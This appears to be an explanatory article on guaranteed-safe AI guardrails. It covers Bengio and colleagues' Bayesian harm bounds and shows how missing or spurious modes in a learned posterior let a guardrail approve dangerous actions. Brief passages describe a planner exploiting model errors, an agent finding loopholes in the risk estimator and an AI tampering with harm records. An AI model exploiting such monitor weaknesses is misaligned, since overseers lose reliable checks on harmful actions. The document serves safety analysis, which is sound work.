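# The exploitation challenge in guaranteed-safe AI: how errors in a learned world model undermine provable safety claims

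## What a safety guarantee from a learned world model claims

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, somewhat like the certification of aircraft and nuclear power plants. The motive is that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. A guarantee may cover a whole system or a single proposed action. For example, before letting an AI system change the settings of a city's water supply, an operator might receive the guarantee "this action causes harm with probability at most one in a million". A proof can show that this number follows from a world model, which is a mathematical description of the world, but not that it holds for the real water supply. If a neural network learned the world model from data, any errors in what it learned carry over to the guarantee.

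*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined guaranteed-safe AI. The approach has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and outputs a quantitative guarantee. Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, overstating the range of possibilities where it cannot be exact.

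The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of such a bound that converges to the right value as computation grows. The converging estimate is by far the weakest, because it comes with no figure for its current error. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above, which requires at least a formula for how much of the space of possibilities the check has covered so far. A system can therefore satisfy their definition without having what they consider a strong guarantee.

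In the formal version, the verifier is a function $V_\psi(\pi, m)$, where $\pi$ is the policy (the rule by which the system picks actions), $m$ is the world model and $\psi$ is the specification. A system counts as guaranteed safe when its value under this function lies in a permissible range. The function does not take the real environment as an input, so if $m$ is wrong, the system can be dangerous even when the verifier is flawless.

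A footnote in the same paper quantifies this. If a policy is proven safe for $n$ steps relative to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and $n$ is a thousand, a proof that harm is impossible in the model guarantees only that the real-world risk is at most about one in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in a billion. For a learned model, someone also has to establish $\epsilon$ for the situations that the policy will actually bring about.

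### Which world models are learned

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. Several levels refer to probabilistic causal models, which describe which quantities directly influence others and with what probabilities.

| Level | World model | Learned from data? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | No explicit model to learn |
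| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Yes |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, testable by whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have written | Yes |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Possibly, with machine learning helping to generate them |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | Usually built by hand or from physics; a learned model might qualify after further checks |
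| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No |

Engineers already write adequate world models by hand for aeroplane controllers, but this may be hopeless for a system that deals with human users, an economy or an ecosystem. That difficulty pushes the programme towards learned models at level 2 or 3.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity is itself evidence that sufficiently accurate models can exist. This is reasonable but limited, because a planner needs accuracy only about the plan it carries out, whereas a verifier needs accuracy about the harms of every plan it might approve. The second reply, which is harder to dispute, is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some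 beliefs about the world, and using a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

### Theories, posteriors and why a network stands in for Bayes' rule

The kind of learned world model discussed here holds many hypotheses at once. Bengio (2023), who co-wrote the definition, explained why in the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, using the example of a robot facing two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has observed. Under the first, going left kills people and going right yields cake. Under the second, going left yields cake and going right does nothing. A robot that commits to the second theory goes left and may kill people, whereas one that considers both goes right, because neither theory predicts harm there.

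Some vocabulary makes this exact. A theory, written $\tau$, is one complete hypothesis about how the data arise, and $\tau^*$ is the true one. The prior $P(\tau)$ is the probability a theory has before the data $D$ come in. The likelihood $P(D \mid \tau)$ is the probability of those data if the theory is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the theory after the data:

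$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P(D \mid \tau')}$$

Priors in this literature usually favour short theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adopts a version in which each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Suppose the lethal-left theory takes three more bits than its rival, so its prior is an eighth as large, but the observed data are eight times as probable under it. The two effects cancel, and each theory has a posterior of one half. Both are then modes, meaning theories or clusters of similar theories that hold substantial posterior probability. The predicted harm of an action is the average of the harm each theory predicts, weighted by the theory's posterior, which is 0.5 for the left door.

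With two theories this is easy, but in general the denominator is a sum over every possible theory. Scoring one theory (prior times likelihood) is laborious but feasible. However, about $10^{90}$ theories fit in just 300 bits, less than a line of text, and no computer can sum over that many. Exact Bayesian inference is therefore usually intractable. The classical workaround, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the space of theories in small random steps that favour probable ones. It tends to stay near whichever mode it has reached, and if the modes are small and far apart, it may take impractically long to reach another.

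Amortised inference replaces this with a neural network, which researchers train once, at great expense, and which then outputs samples or probabilities in a single quick pass. The probabilities it gives to theories form the learned posterior, $q(\tau \mid D)$. What Bengio hopes to gain is generalisation: having seen three modes at the corners of a square, a network may guess that a fourth exists. His group's method, the generative flow network, trains a network to produce theories in proportion to their score. In its simplest form, the training loss for one theory is

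$$\ell(\tau) = \Big(\log \hat{Z} + \log q(\tau \mid D) - \log\big[P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the network's own estimate of the intractable sum. If the loss is zero for every theory, then $q(\tau \mid D)\,\hat{Z}$ equals the score everywhere. Since the values of $q$ add up to one, $\hat{Z}$ must be the true sum and $q$ must be the exact posterior. That is an elegant result, and it is why Bengio can say that in this approach more computation should bring more safety.

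This result depends on the condition holding "for every theory", however. In the doors example, if training only ever samples the theory on which the left door is safe, the network can give that theory a probability of practically one and set $\hat{Z}$ to its score alone. It would then show almost no loss on anything it has been tested on, while leaving out the lethal theory. The mathematics rules this out only if training keeps sampling from the whole space, which a finite training run cannot do when the space is exponentially large. There is also little experience with these methods at scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that researchers had tried them only on theories from particular domains, short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models.

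### From the world to a verdict

Between the world and the sentence "at most one in a million" there are now several steps:

true theory $\tau^*$ → exact posterior $P(\tau \mid D)$ → learned posterior $q(\tau \mid D)$ → finite sampling or search → threshold decision

**From the true theory to the exact posterior.** The true theory may not be among the candidates. A theory with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the data, so *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero. If the true theory is absent, then with enough independent data the posterior settles on the candidates closest to it in relative entropy, a measure of how well one distribution stands in for another. The candidates that best fit the observed data may not be the ones that best predict harm. Even if the true theory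 is present, finite data may leave it with a low posterior. Bengio raised this case in his talk. If the lethal-left theory is true but has an exact posterior of one in ten million, the average puts the risk of the left door at one in ten million, and opening a door that is certain to kill passes the test. The paper's theorems on harm address this by using the most alarming theory that is still plausible instead of the average, but they assume that the posterior is exact.

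**From the exact posterior to the learned one.** The learned posterior adds the network's own errors. The network may give almost no probability to a theory that the data support (a missing mode), or get the theory's numbers somewhat wrong (an error in detail). It may also treat as plausible a theory that the data do not support (a spurious mode). Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that explains data without pursuing goals of its own. In it, a second network directly answers questions such as "how probable is harm?" and trains partly on examples that the first network generates. Any theory that the first network never generates is therefore missing from those examples too.

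**From the learned posterior to an estimate.** Nobody can enumerate $q$ either, so the verifier samples from it or searches it. If $q$ gives the lethal theory a probability of 1 per cent, a hundred samples will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. To support a figure of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence by sampling alone, the verifier needs about three million simulated outcomes, none of them harmful. Even then, the figure bounds the probability of harm under $q$, not under $P$. If a search for the most alarming plausible theory stops early, it can underestimate the worst case but not overestimate it.

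A guardrail rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. This comparison alone ignores the uncertainty in the estimate, so Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold where that uncertainty is large. Small permitted risks also accumulate. If the threshold is one in a million, a million independent actions that each carry exactly that risk have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one harm.

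A correct proof removes none of these errors, because the verifier can certify only that a quantity computed from $q$ lies below the threshold. For the robot whose learned posterior has lost the lethal theory, a theorem prover could check every line of that computation and find no mistake, and the robot would still go left. Defining harm carefully does not avoid the problem either. In the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the posterior must also represent ambiguity about what counts as harm, so errors about the meaning of "harm" can enter at the same points as errors about chemistry.

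### Two meanings of "exploitation"

In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "the exploitation challenge" narrowly. They borrow it from reinforcement learning (training by reward), which distinguishes exploring new options from exploiting those already found. They picture the space of theories as a landscape in which altitude is probability and the modes are mountains. Exploration fails when it misses a mountain, while exploitation fails when it puts the peak of a known mountain in the wrong place, and the pieces of a theory may not quite fit together. They expect exploitation to be the easier problem because machine learning already has techniques for estimating a trained predictor's error, and those estimates can be used to make a guardrail more conservative.

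"Exploitation" also has its everyday meaning of taking advantage of a weakness, which an optimiser does to a model without intent. The same paper warns that when a world model is overconfident, a search for good policies can discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Bengio illustrated this in 2023 with two curves, a true reward function and an estimate of it. The curves look close on a random sample of points, but a search for the highest point of the estimate tends to land where they differ. The remedy in the Scientist AI paper is to represent uncertainty properly instead of fitting one best explanation. That would help a great deal if the learned posterior were close to the exact one, but that is uncertain at the points where the search lands.

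A hypothetical example shows how the two meanings are connected. Suppose a world model understates the danger of one action in a million. An audit of randomly chosen actions would probably miss the error. But if a planner compares ten million candidate actions, about ten will carry it. The planner takes the action with the highest predicted payoff among those that pass the guardrail. If dangerous shortcuts tend to have high payoffs, the guardrail removes the ones that the model scores correctly and leaves those ten at the top of the list. An error that is negligible on average then determines what the system does. For a safety claim, the exploitation challenge is therefore broader than the 2025 usage, because the learned model has to be accurate wherever somebody uses it, including where a search favours its errors.

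Like planning, training is a search, but over network weights instead of actions. In a seminar abstract, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asked whether the optimisation that trains the posterior could itself create loopholes "with an optimistic bias regarding harm". If it did, the learned posterior would lean towards classifying dangerous actions as safe, even before a planner had proposed any. The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues separately for the accuracy of such a predictor and for its safety.

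## The harm bounds that hold when the posterior is exact

If a guardrail had the exact posterior, it could compute a proven upper bound on the true probability of harm, even with the true theory unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio and colleagues derives several such bounds. In the version published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Proposition 3.3 covers independent data, and Propositions 4.2, 4.3 and 4.5 cover data that depend on earlier observations.

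The reasoning behind these bounds starts from a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging the estimates gives each member an equal vote, which works if the majority agrees with the member who is right. But if nine of ten members put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 90 per cent, the average is about 9 per cent, and a guardrail with a threshold of 10 per cent lets the action through. To be safe whoever is right, the committee has to use the highest estimate, which cannot be lower than the correct one.

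A large enough set of theories includes implausible ones. For example, the theory that everything has gone well so far but the next action will kill everyone fits any record of past successes perfectly. If every such theory could block an action, no action would ever be allowed. The bounds therefore weigh the harm each theory predicts against its posterior probability, and they differ in how they do this.

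### When the data are independent

Let $x$ be a situation together with a proposed action, and let $h_\tau(x)$ be the probability of harm that theory $\tau$ predicts for $x$. Harm can be an event recorded in the data or a judgement about the state the action leads to. Developers need some process that produces information about harm, though they do not have to write down a safety rule. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of this process to later work.

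In the simpler setting, every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. A developer could approximate this by running a fixed policy many times and picking recorded steps at random. The guardrail then looks for the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm:

$$\tilde\tau \in \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\, h_\tau(x)$$

Proposition 3.3 states that, with probability one, there is some number of observations $N$ after which this cautious theory always bounds the true risk: $h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x)$.

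The proof is short. Independent data keep favouring the true theory, so from some point on it has a higher posterior than any rival. (This follows from a 1949 theorem by the mathematician J. L. Doob.) After that point,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\, h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\, h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\, h_{\tau^*}(x)$$

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the right inequality holds because $\tilde\tau$ maximises the product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives the bound. The same $N$ works for every action because it depends only on when the true theory's posterior becomes the highest.

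Before $N$, the rule can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.2 and predicts harm with probability 0.9, while its only rival has a posterior of 0.8 and predicts harm with probability 0.3. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its harm probability gives 0.18 for the true theory and 0.24 for the rival, so the guardrail selects the rival and sets an upper bound of 0.3 on a risk of 0.9. If more data raise the true theory's posterior to 0.6, the products become 0.54 and 0.12, so the guardrail selects the true theory and the bound is correct at 0.9.

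The data do not show whether $N$ has passed, and Proposition 3.3 does not give its size. Bengio and colleagues do show how fast the true theory gains on a rival. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and the rival's by the relative entropy between the two theories. That is fast when the theories often disagree and very slow when they disagree only about rare situations, such as the emergencies that safety claims often concern. For example, a rival theory of the water supply might differ from the true one only in an emergency that makes up one in a million observations. In that emergency, the true theory gives a burst main a probability of 50 per cent, and the rival gives it 1 per cent. If the rival's prior is 1,024 times larger, because it takes ten fewer bits to write down, the true theory needs about 4.3 million observations on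 average for its posterior to equal the rival's.

### When the data depend on the agent's own choices

A deployed AI system's actions affect what it later observes, so its data are not independent. Bengio and colleagues therefore drop the assumption of independence. Their bounds hold after any number of observations, rather than after some unknown number $N$, but only with probability $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$.

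The harm bounds all depend on the inverse of the true theory's posterior, $W_t = 1/P(\tau^* \mid D_t)$, where $D_t$ is the first $t$ observations. When the true theory generates the data, $W_t$ never rises on average. For example, suppose the true theory is that a coin is fair, its only rival is that the coin always lands heads, and each has a prior of one half, so $W_0 = 2$. After a head, the posterior of the true theory falls to one third and $W_1 = 3$. After a tail, it rises to one and $W_1 = 1$. Since the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely and the average of $W_1$ is 2, the same as $W_0$.

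A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average is unlikely ever to become very large. Ville's inequality, a classical result about betting, makes this precise: the probability that $W_t$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Otherwise an investor could buy a share priced at $W_0$, hold it until the price had multiplied by $1/\delta$, and expect a profit. Translated back into posteriors, this is Proposition 4.2:

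$$\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta, \quad P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\, P(\tau^*) \ \text{ for all } t$$

If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, its posterior never drops below 0.0005, with 95 per cent probability.

That floor is low, but Bengio and colleagues show that no general argument can raise it much. In their example, the first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true theory and is certain under the rival. With the same numbers, there is a 5 per cent chance that this observation lowers the true theory's posterior to about 0.000505, just above the floor. The posterior then stays there, because the two theories make identical predictions about all later observations.

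Getting from this floor to a bound on harm takes two lines of algebra. Proposition 4.2 says that $P(\tau^* \mid D_t)/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ is at least 1, so multiplying the true risk by it cannot make the risk smaller:

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \;\le\; \frac{P(\tau^* \mid D_t)\, h_{\tau^*}(x)}{\delta\, P(\tau^*)} \;\le\; \sup_{\tau} \frac{P(\tau \mid D_t)\, h_\tau(x)}{\delta\, P(\tau^*)}$$

The second step replaces the unknown true theory with whichever theory makes the expression largest (the supremum, or "sup"). This gives Proposition 4.3, the paper's "weak harm probability bound". With a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ of 0.05, the factor $1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ is 2,000. If any theory's product of posterior and harm exceeds 0.0005, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless, since every probability is at most 1. Certifying a risk of at most one in a million requires every product to be at most one in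 two billion.

Proposition 4.5 avoids the factor by leaving implausible theories out altogether. The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The theories it keeps form the plausible set. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always in the set, because its posterior stays above $\alpha$ and the combined posterior can never exceed 1. The highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is then a ceiling on the true risk:

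$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} h_\tau(x)$$

With the numbers used so far, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. The set of admitted theories is always finite. If the leading theory has a posterior of one half, an $\alpha$ just under 0.0005 admits at most about 1,400.

The rules can give very different risk estimates. Suppose the risk of an action is one in a million under a reassuring theory and 30 per cent under an alarming one. The table gives the estimates for two possible posterior probabilities of the alarming theory, with a factor of 2,000 and $\alpha = 0.00049$.

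| Rule | Alarming theory has posterior 0.0006 | Alarming theory has posterior 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.00018 | 0.00012 |
| Most alarming product (Prop. 3.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product times 2,000 (Prop. 4.3) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Maximum over the plausible set (Prop. 4.5) | 0.3 | 0.000001 |

In the right-hand column, Proposition 4.5 gives a lower figure than the plain average. The lower figure is legitimate because, if the alarming theory were true, its posterior would have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling so low. But the cut-off is abrupt, and changing one posterior by a factor of 1.5 moves the ceiling by a factor of 300,000. A modest error in a learned posterior could do the same.

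Bengio and colleagues prefer the plausible set because its bound is much stronger, but they warn that the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

### Choosing δ and guessing the prior

A $\delta$ of 5 per cent is large compared with the risks that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to rule out. Here $\delta$ is the probability that the history of observations is misleading enough to break the bound, in which case the guardrail may be wrong about every action it approves. The overall probability that an approved action causes harm is therefore at most the guardrail's threshold plus $\delta$. An operator who wants that total to be one in a million could set the threshold and $\delta$ to one in two million each. With a prior of 0.01 on the true theory, $\alpha$ would then have to be below five in a billion.

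At a threshold of five in a billion, the plausible set again includes theories that predict disaster without evidence. One example is the best current theory with the added clause "but the next action kills everyone". If the clause adds twenty bits to the theory's description, the modified theory has about a millionth of the original's posterior, because both fit the past equally well. That is far above the threshold, so the modified theory belongs to the plausible set and the guardrail rejects every action. The next observation refutes it, but a similar theory about the following action takes its place.

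Nobody knows $P(\tau^*)$ either, because that would require knowing which theory is true, so in practice someone has to assume a minimum. A prior of 0.01 is generous because, if each bit halves the prior, it corresponds to a theory less than seven bits long. A true theory 300 bits long would have a prior of about $10^{-90}$, and with $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ would have to be of the order of $10^{-92}$. Proposition 4.5 does not justify an $\alpha$ chosen because it gives convenient results, so anyone who relies on the proposition should state the prior they assume for the true theory and explain why it is not lower.

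The plausible set has an advantage when an AI system might tamper with the records of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm has occurred with a theory of when harm is recorded. The two make the same predictions while the recording works, so no data can favour one over the other. Once the recording fails, the data start to favour the theory about records, and a system that learns from them will come to treat unrecorded harm as no harm. Until then, a small enough $\alpha$ very probably keeps the theory about real harm in the set, so the guardrail can reject the first attempt at tampering if people count tampering itself as harmful. It has to reject that attempt, because a successful one would corrupt the evidence.

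### The exploding bandit

To see how the rules behave, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms. There were 10 arms, each described by a vector of ten zeros and ones that the agent could see. Another vector of ten zeros and ones was hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both its vector and the hidden vector had a one, and the actual reward varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors was a theory, and all had the same prior probability.

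If a reward exceeded the average of the best arm, the bandit exploded and the agent died. The best arm was therefore the most dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion at each pull. The averages were whole numbers, and the risk was about 16 per cent for an arm with an average one below the best and about 2.3 per cent for an arm two below. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The agent chose at random among the permitted arms, but was more likely to pick those with higher expected reward.

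Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails at several rejection thresholds. The first used the cautious theory of Proposition 3.3, the second used the plausible set of Proposition 4.5 with various values of $\alpha$, and the third averaged over the posterior. The fourth used the true theory, which was unavailable to the others, as a standard of comparison.

Even under the cheating guardrail, a fair number of agents died at a threshold of 0.1, although none died at sufficiently small thresholds. Deaths are expected at 0.1 because that threshold permits arms with a 2.3 per cent risk of death per pull, and an agent that pulls such an arm 25 times dies about 44 per cent of the time. Under the guardrail that averaged over the posterior, no agents died at small thresholds either. At larger thresholds, slightly more of them died than under the cheating guardrail, and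 they earned somewhat less.

With the plausible set, the outcome depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the set contained little more than the leading theory, so the guardrail rarely rejected anything and agents died too early to collect much reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at generous thresholds, so agents rarely died but collected little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as averaging. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the plausible set with a small $\alpha$. No theorem supported it here, since the data were not independent and some hidden vectors were equivalent to one another.

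Averaging probably did so well, despite the objection illustrated by the committee picture, because the simulation drew each hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Under that condition, the average is correct across many episodes, in that about 5 per cent of the arms to which it assigns a 5 per cent risk explode. The real world is a single draw from an unknown distribution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how averaging would perform there.

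Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes with an agent that picked arms uniformly and neither died nor had any arm rejected. They measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Each theory in this setting has a prior of 1/1,024, so Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, and guarantees a rate of 95 per cent only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005. For large $\alpha$, the estimates were high enough far more often than the proposition requires, but this was due to the safer arms. For the most dangerous arm, whose true risk was 50 per cent, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. A coverage figure averaged over all actions can hide this, so it is worth asking for the same figure on the most dangerous ones.

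These simulations all used an exact posterior rather than a learned one. With only 1,024 theories, a computer can apply Bayes' rule to each, and Bengio confirms in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the toy settings allowed exact calculation. The results illustrate how the decision rules behave with an exact posterior, but give no evidence about a neural network's approximation of one.

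### What the bounds take for granted

All four propositions require the true theory to have a prior above zero and the candidates to be countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This excludes, for example, a set with one theory for every real number that could be a pipe's failure rate. If the prior is spread smoothly over a continuous range, each exact value has a prior of zero, so the floor in Proposition 4.2 is also zero. Other theorems show that the posterior for a continuous family concentrates near the truth under further conditions, but the harm bounds do not follow automatically from them.

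The propositions also assume that the guardrail has the exact posterior. More computation can bring a learned posterior closer to the exact one, and Bengio notes that this does not require unlimited data. But any finite computation leaves the posterior only partly converged, and none of the propositions covers that case.

Bengio lists the problems that remain before the theory could become a working guardrail:

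- **Overcaution.** A guardrail has to avoid underestimating harm without overestimating it enormously.
- **Computing the posterior.** He considers amortised inference a plausible route, and cites work on symbolic models as a sign that it is feasible.
- **Finding the cautious theory.** This search has to happen each time the system proposes an action. One option is to train a network to sample theories in a way that concentrates on the highest-scoring ones.
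- **Partial theories.** A complete theory of the world is generally too large to work with. Bounds that need only partial explanations would resemble the cautionary stories people tell themselves before a risky decision.
- **Harm in ordinary language.** Someone has to turn a written specification into an event with a probability, perhaps by keeping a distribution over its possible formal meanings.
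- **Approximation error.** The estimates will come from an imperfect learned predictor.

He asks of approximation error, "How do we correct conservatively for the potentially dangerous errors made by this predictor?" He considers the question especially important for neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and worries that the agent proposing the actions may have learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

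## Telling missing modes from errors in detail

A working guardrail would have to use a learned posterior, and some errors in that posterior are more dangerous than others. Bengio's February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* sorts these errors into three classes: missing modes, spurious modes, and slightly inaccurate probabilities for the right theories. The third class is one kind of error in detail.

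Bengio considers missing modes the really serious danger. Spurious modes worry him less because they could make a system too cautious, and he expects developers to be able to correct inaccurate probabilities. This ranking follows from his proposed safety rule, which rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. A missing theory may be the only one that would have ruled out a dangerous action, while an extra theory seems only to rule out more actions, some of them needlessly.

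The errors also differ in how easy they are to find. Missing theories are the hardest to find because they almost never come up when developers sample from the network. A theory to which the network gives substantial probability will come up, and developers can then compare its learned probability with its prior times its likelihood. This exposes spurious theories and inaccurate probabilities, which further training can correct.

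When a generative flow network's loss is averaged over its own samples, a theory the network has missed can add less to the loss than one whose probability is slightly off. Suppose a theory has an exact posterior of 0.02 and the network's estimate $\hat{Z}$ is correct. If the learned probability is 0.015, the loss for that theory is about 0.08. If it is one in a million, the loss is about 98. But the network samples the theory about once in 67 draws in the first case and once in a million in the second, so the theory adds less than a tenth as much to the average loss when it is missing as when its probability is slightly off. Bengio therefore wants to draw theories from other sources too, such as a more exploratory generator and the scientific literature.

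Bengio's design uses the same posterior to choose actions and to reject unsafe ones, so the guardrail cannot independently check for errors caused by a theory missing from that posterior. He still expects the design to make confidently wrong predictions about harm less often than a system that commits to a single theory.

Researchers had already found that a single accuracy score for an image generator can hide the difference between missing and spurious modes. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) compared images from five classes, such as five handwritten digits, with sets that covered fewer or more classes. The Fréchet inception distance, a common score, was similar for a set missing one class and a set with one extra. Measuring precision and recall separately distinguished the two, since recall fell when classes were missing and precision fell when there were extra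 ones. But *Position* (2025), which includes a similar test with ten clusters of points, five of them real, argues that all current metrics of this kind are flawed. Both tests also require the experimenter to know the real classes in advance, and nobody has such a list for the theories that might explain a body of data.

### One action under three theories

In a hypothetical case that tests Bengio's ranking, three theories of a water supply fit the records, and an operator asks whether changing the settings is safe.

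| Theory | Exact posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| C (true) | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The guardrail rejects the action if any theory with a posterior of at least 0.01 predicts harm with probability above 0.05. The posterior cutoff is a simplified version of the rule that defines the plausible set in Proposition 4.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the two rules agree here, because C is the least probable theory, so its posterior and those of the more probable theories sum to 1.

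With the exact posterior, C is above the cut-off and the guardrail rejects the action. The average harm over the three theories is 0.0197, so a guardrail that used this average would have accepted it.

Suppose a network has learned the posterior and gives C a probability of one in a million, which is below the cut-off. Neither A nor B predicts harm above 0.05, so the guardrail accepts an action that is 90 per cent likely to cause harm. Bengio worries most about this failure. If the network instead gives C a probability of 0.015, C stays above the cut-off and the guardrail still rejects the action, so the ranking holds up to this point.

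But if the learned probability of C is 0.009, C falls just below the cut-off and the guardrail accepts the action, as it did when C was missing. The closer the exact posterior is to the cut-off, the smaller the error needed to cause this. Such an error is still correctable, as Bengio says, because C would come up about once in 111 samples, but until someone corrects it, it is as dangerous as a missing mode.

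*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not use the three classes and defines the danger as confidence that the exact posterior does not support. For a chosen level $\rho$, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below $\rho/2$ when the exact posterior gives more than $\rho$, or if it makes the mirror-image error near 1. An understated probability can therefore count as a failure at some level only if it is less than half the exact one. For theory C, a learned probability of 0.009 counts as a failure at $\rho = 0.019$, while 0.015 never does. But the definition does not depend on a guardrail's cut-off. If the exact posterior of C were 0.011 and the learned one 0.009, there would be no failure at any level, yet the guardrail would still accept the action.

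### When a spurious theory hides the true one

The probabilities in a posterior add up to one, so giving more probability to a spurious theory leaves less for the others. Bengio's argument that spurious modes only add caution would be correct if a posterior were instead a list of theories with no probabilities attached.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a spurious theory D, under which the action causes harm with probability 0.001. If the probabilities of the other theories shrink in proportion, A falls to 0.36, B to 0.032 and C to 0.008. C is now below the cut-off, so the guardrail accepts the action. The network still gives the true theory some probability, and the probabilities of A, B and C are still in the right proportions. In this example, any spurious theory that predicts a low probability of harm would have the same effect if the network gave it a probability above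 0.5.

The rule in Bengio's essay has the same weakness. It tests whether any theory's joint probability with harm, rather than its posterior alone, exceeds a threshold. For C, this joint probability falls from 0.018 to 0.0072 when D appears, so the verdict changes if the threshold lies between those numbers.

If D had predicted a high probability of harm, the guardrail would have rejected the action because of D, and Bengio's conclusion would hold. Spurious theories are dangerous when they give the action in question a low probability of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that if a theory attributing the data to a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, the effect would be "conservative besides", because the theory would give that agent's harms a high probability. This holds only for actions on which the theory predicts harm. If the theory treats an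 action as harmless, it takes posterior weight from theories that give the action a higher probability of harm, just as D does.

An error like D is easy to find. It would appear in six out of ten samples from the network, and Bengio points out that developers can check sampled theories against the data and train the network to drop those that do not fit.

The plausible set in Proposition 4.5 also gives some protection that a fixed cut-off does not. Suppose the network spreads the 0.6 over 600,000 spurious theories, each with a probability of one in a million. C still has a probability of 0.008, which is below a fixed cut-off of 0.01. But the plausible set compares C only with the theories ranked above it, which are now A and B. C has 2 per cent of the three theories' combined probability of 0.4, the same share as under the exact posterior, so it stays in the set when $\alpha = 0.01$. It drops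 out only if the spurious probability is on theories ranked above it, as with D.

Crowding out can happen even when the computation is perfect. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) describes "model dilution", in which the posterior of every model, including the true one, falls as researchers add candidates. The paper calls the results conservative because they understate the probability of likely models, but this makes a guardrail with a fixed cut-off less cautious. Proposition 4.5 allows for dilution because extra candidates normally also lower the true theory's prior, which forces a smaller $\alpha$. A cut-off set before the candidates are added does not adjust in this way.

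The next table compares the errors. When C loses probability to A and B, they share it in proportion to their posteriors.

| Learned posterior | Probability of C | Times too small | Average harm | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.01 | Harm estimate from the rule in Prop. 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0197 | Reject | 0.9 |
| Small error | 0.015 | 1.33 | 0.0152 | Reject | 0.9 |
| Small error across the cut-off | 0.009 | 2.2 | 0.0098 | Accept | 0.9 |
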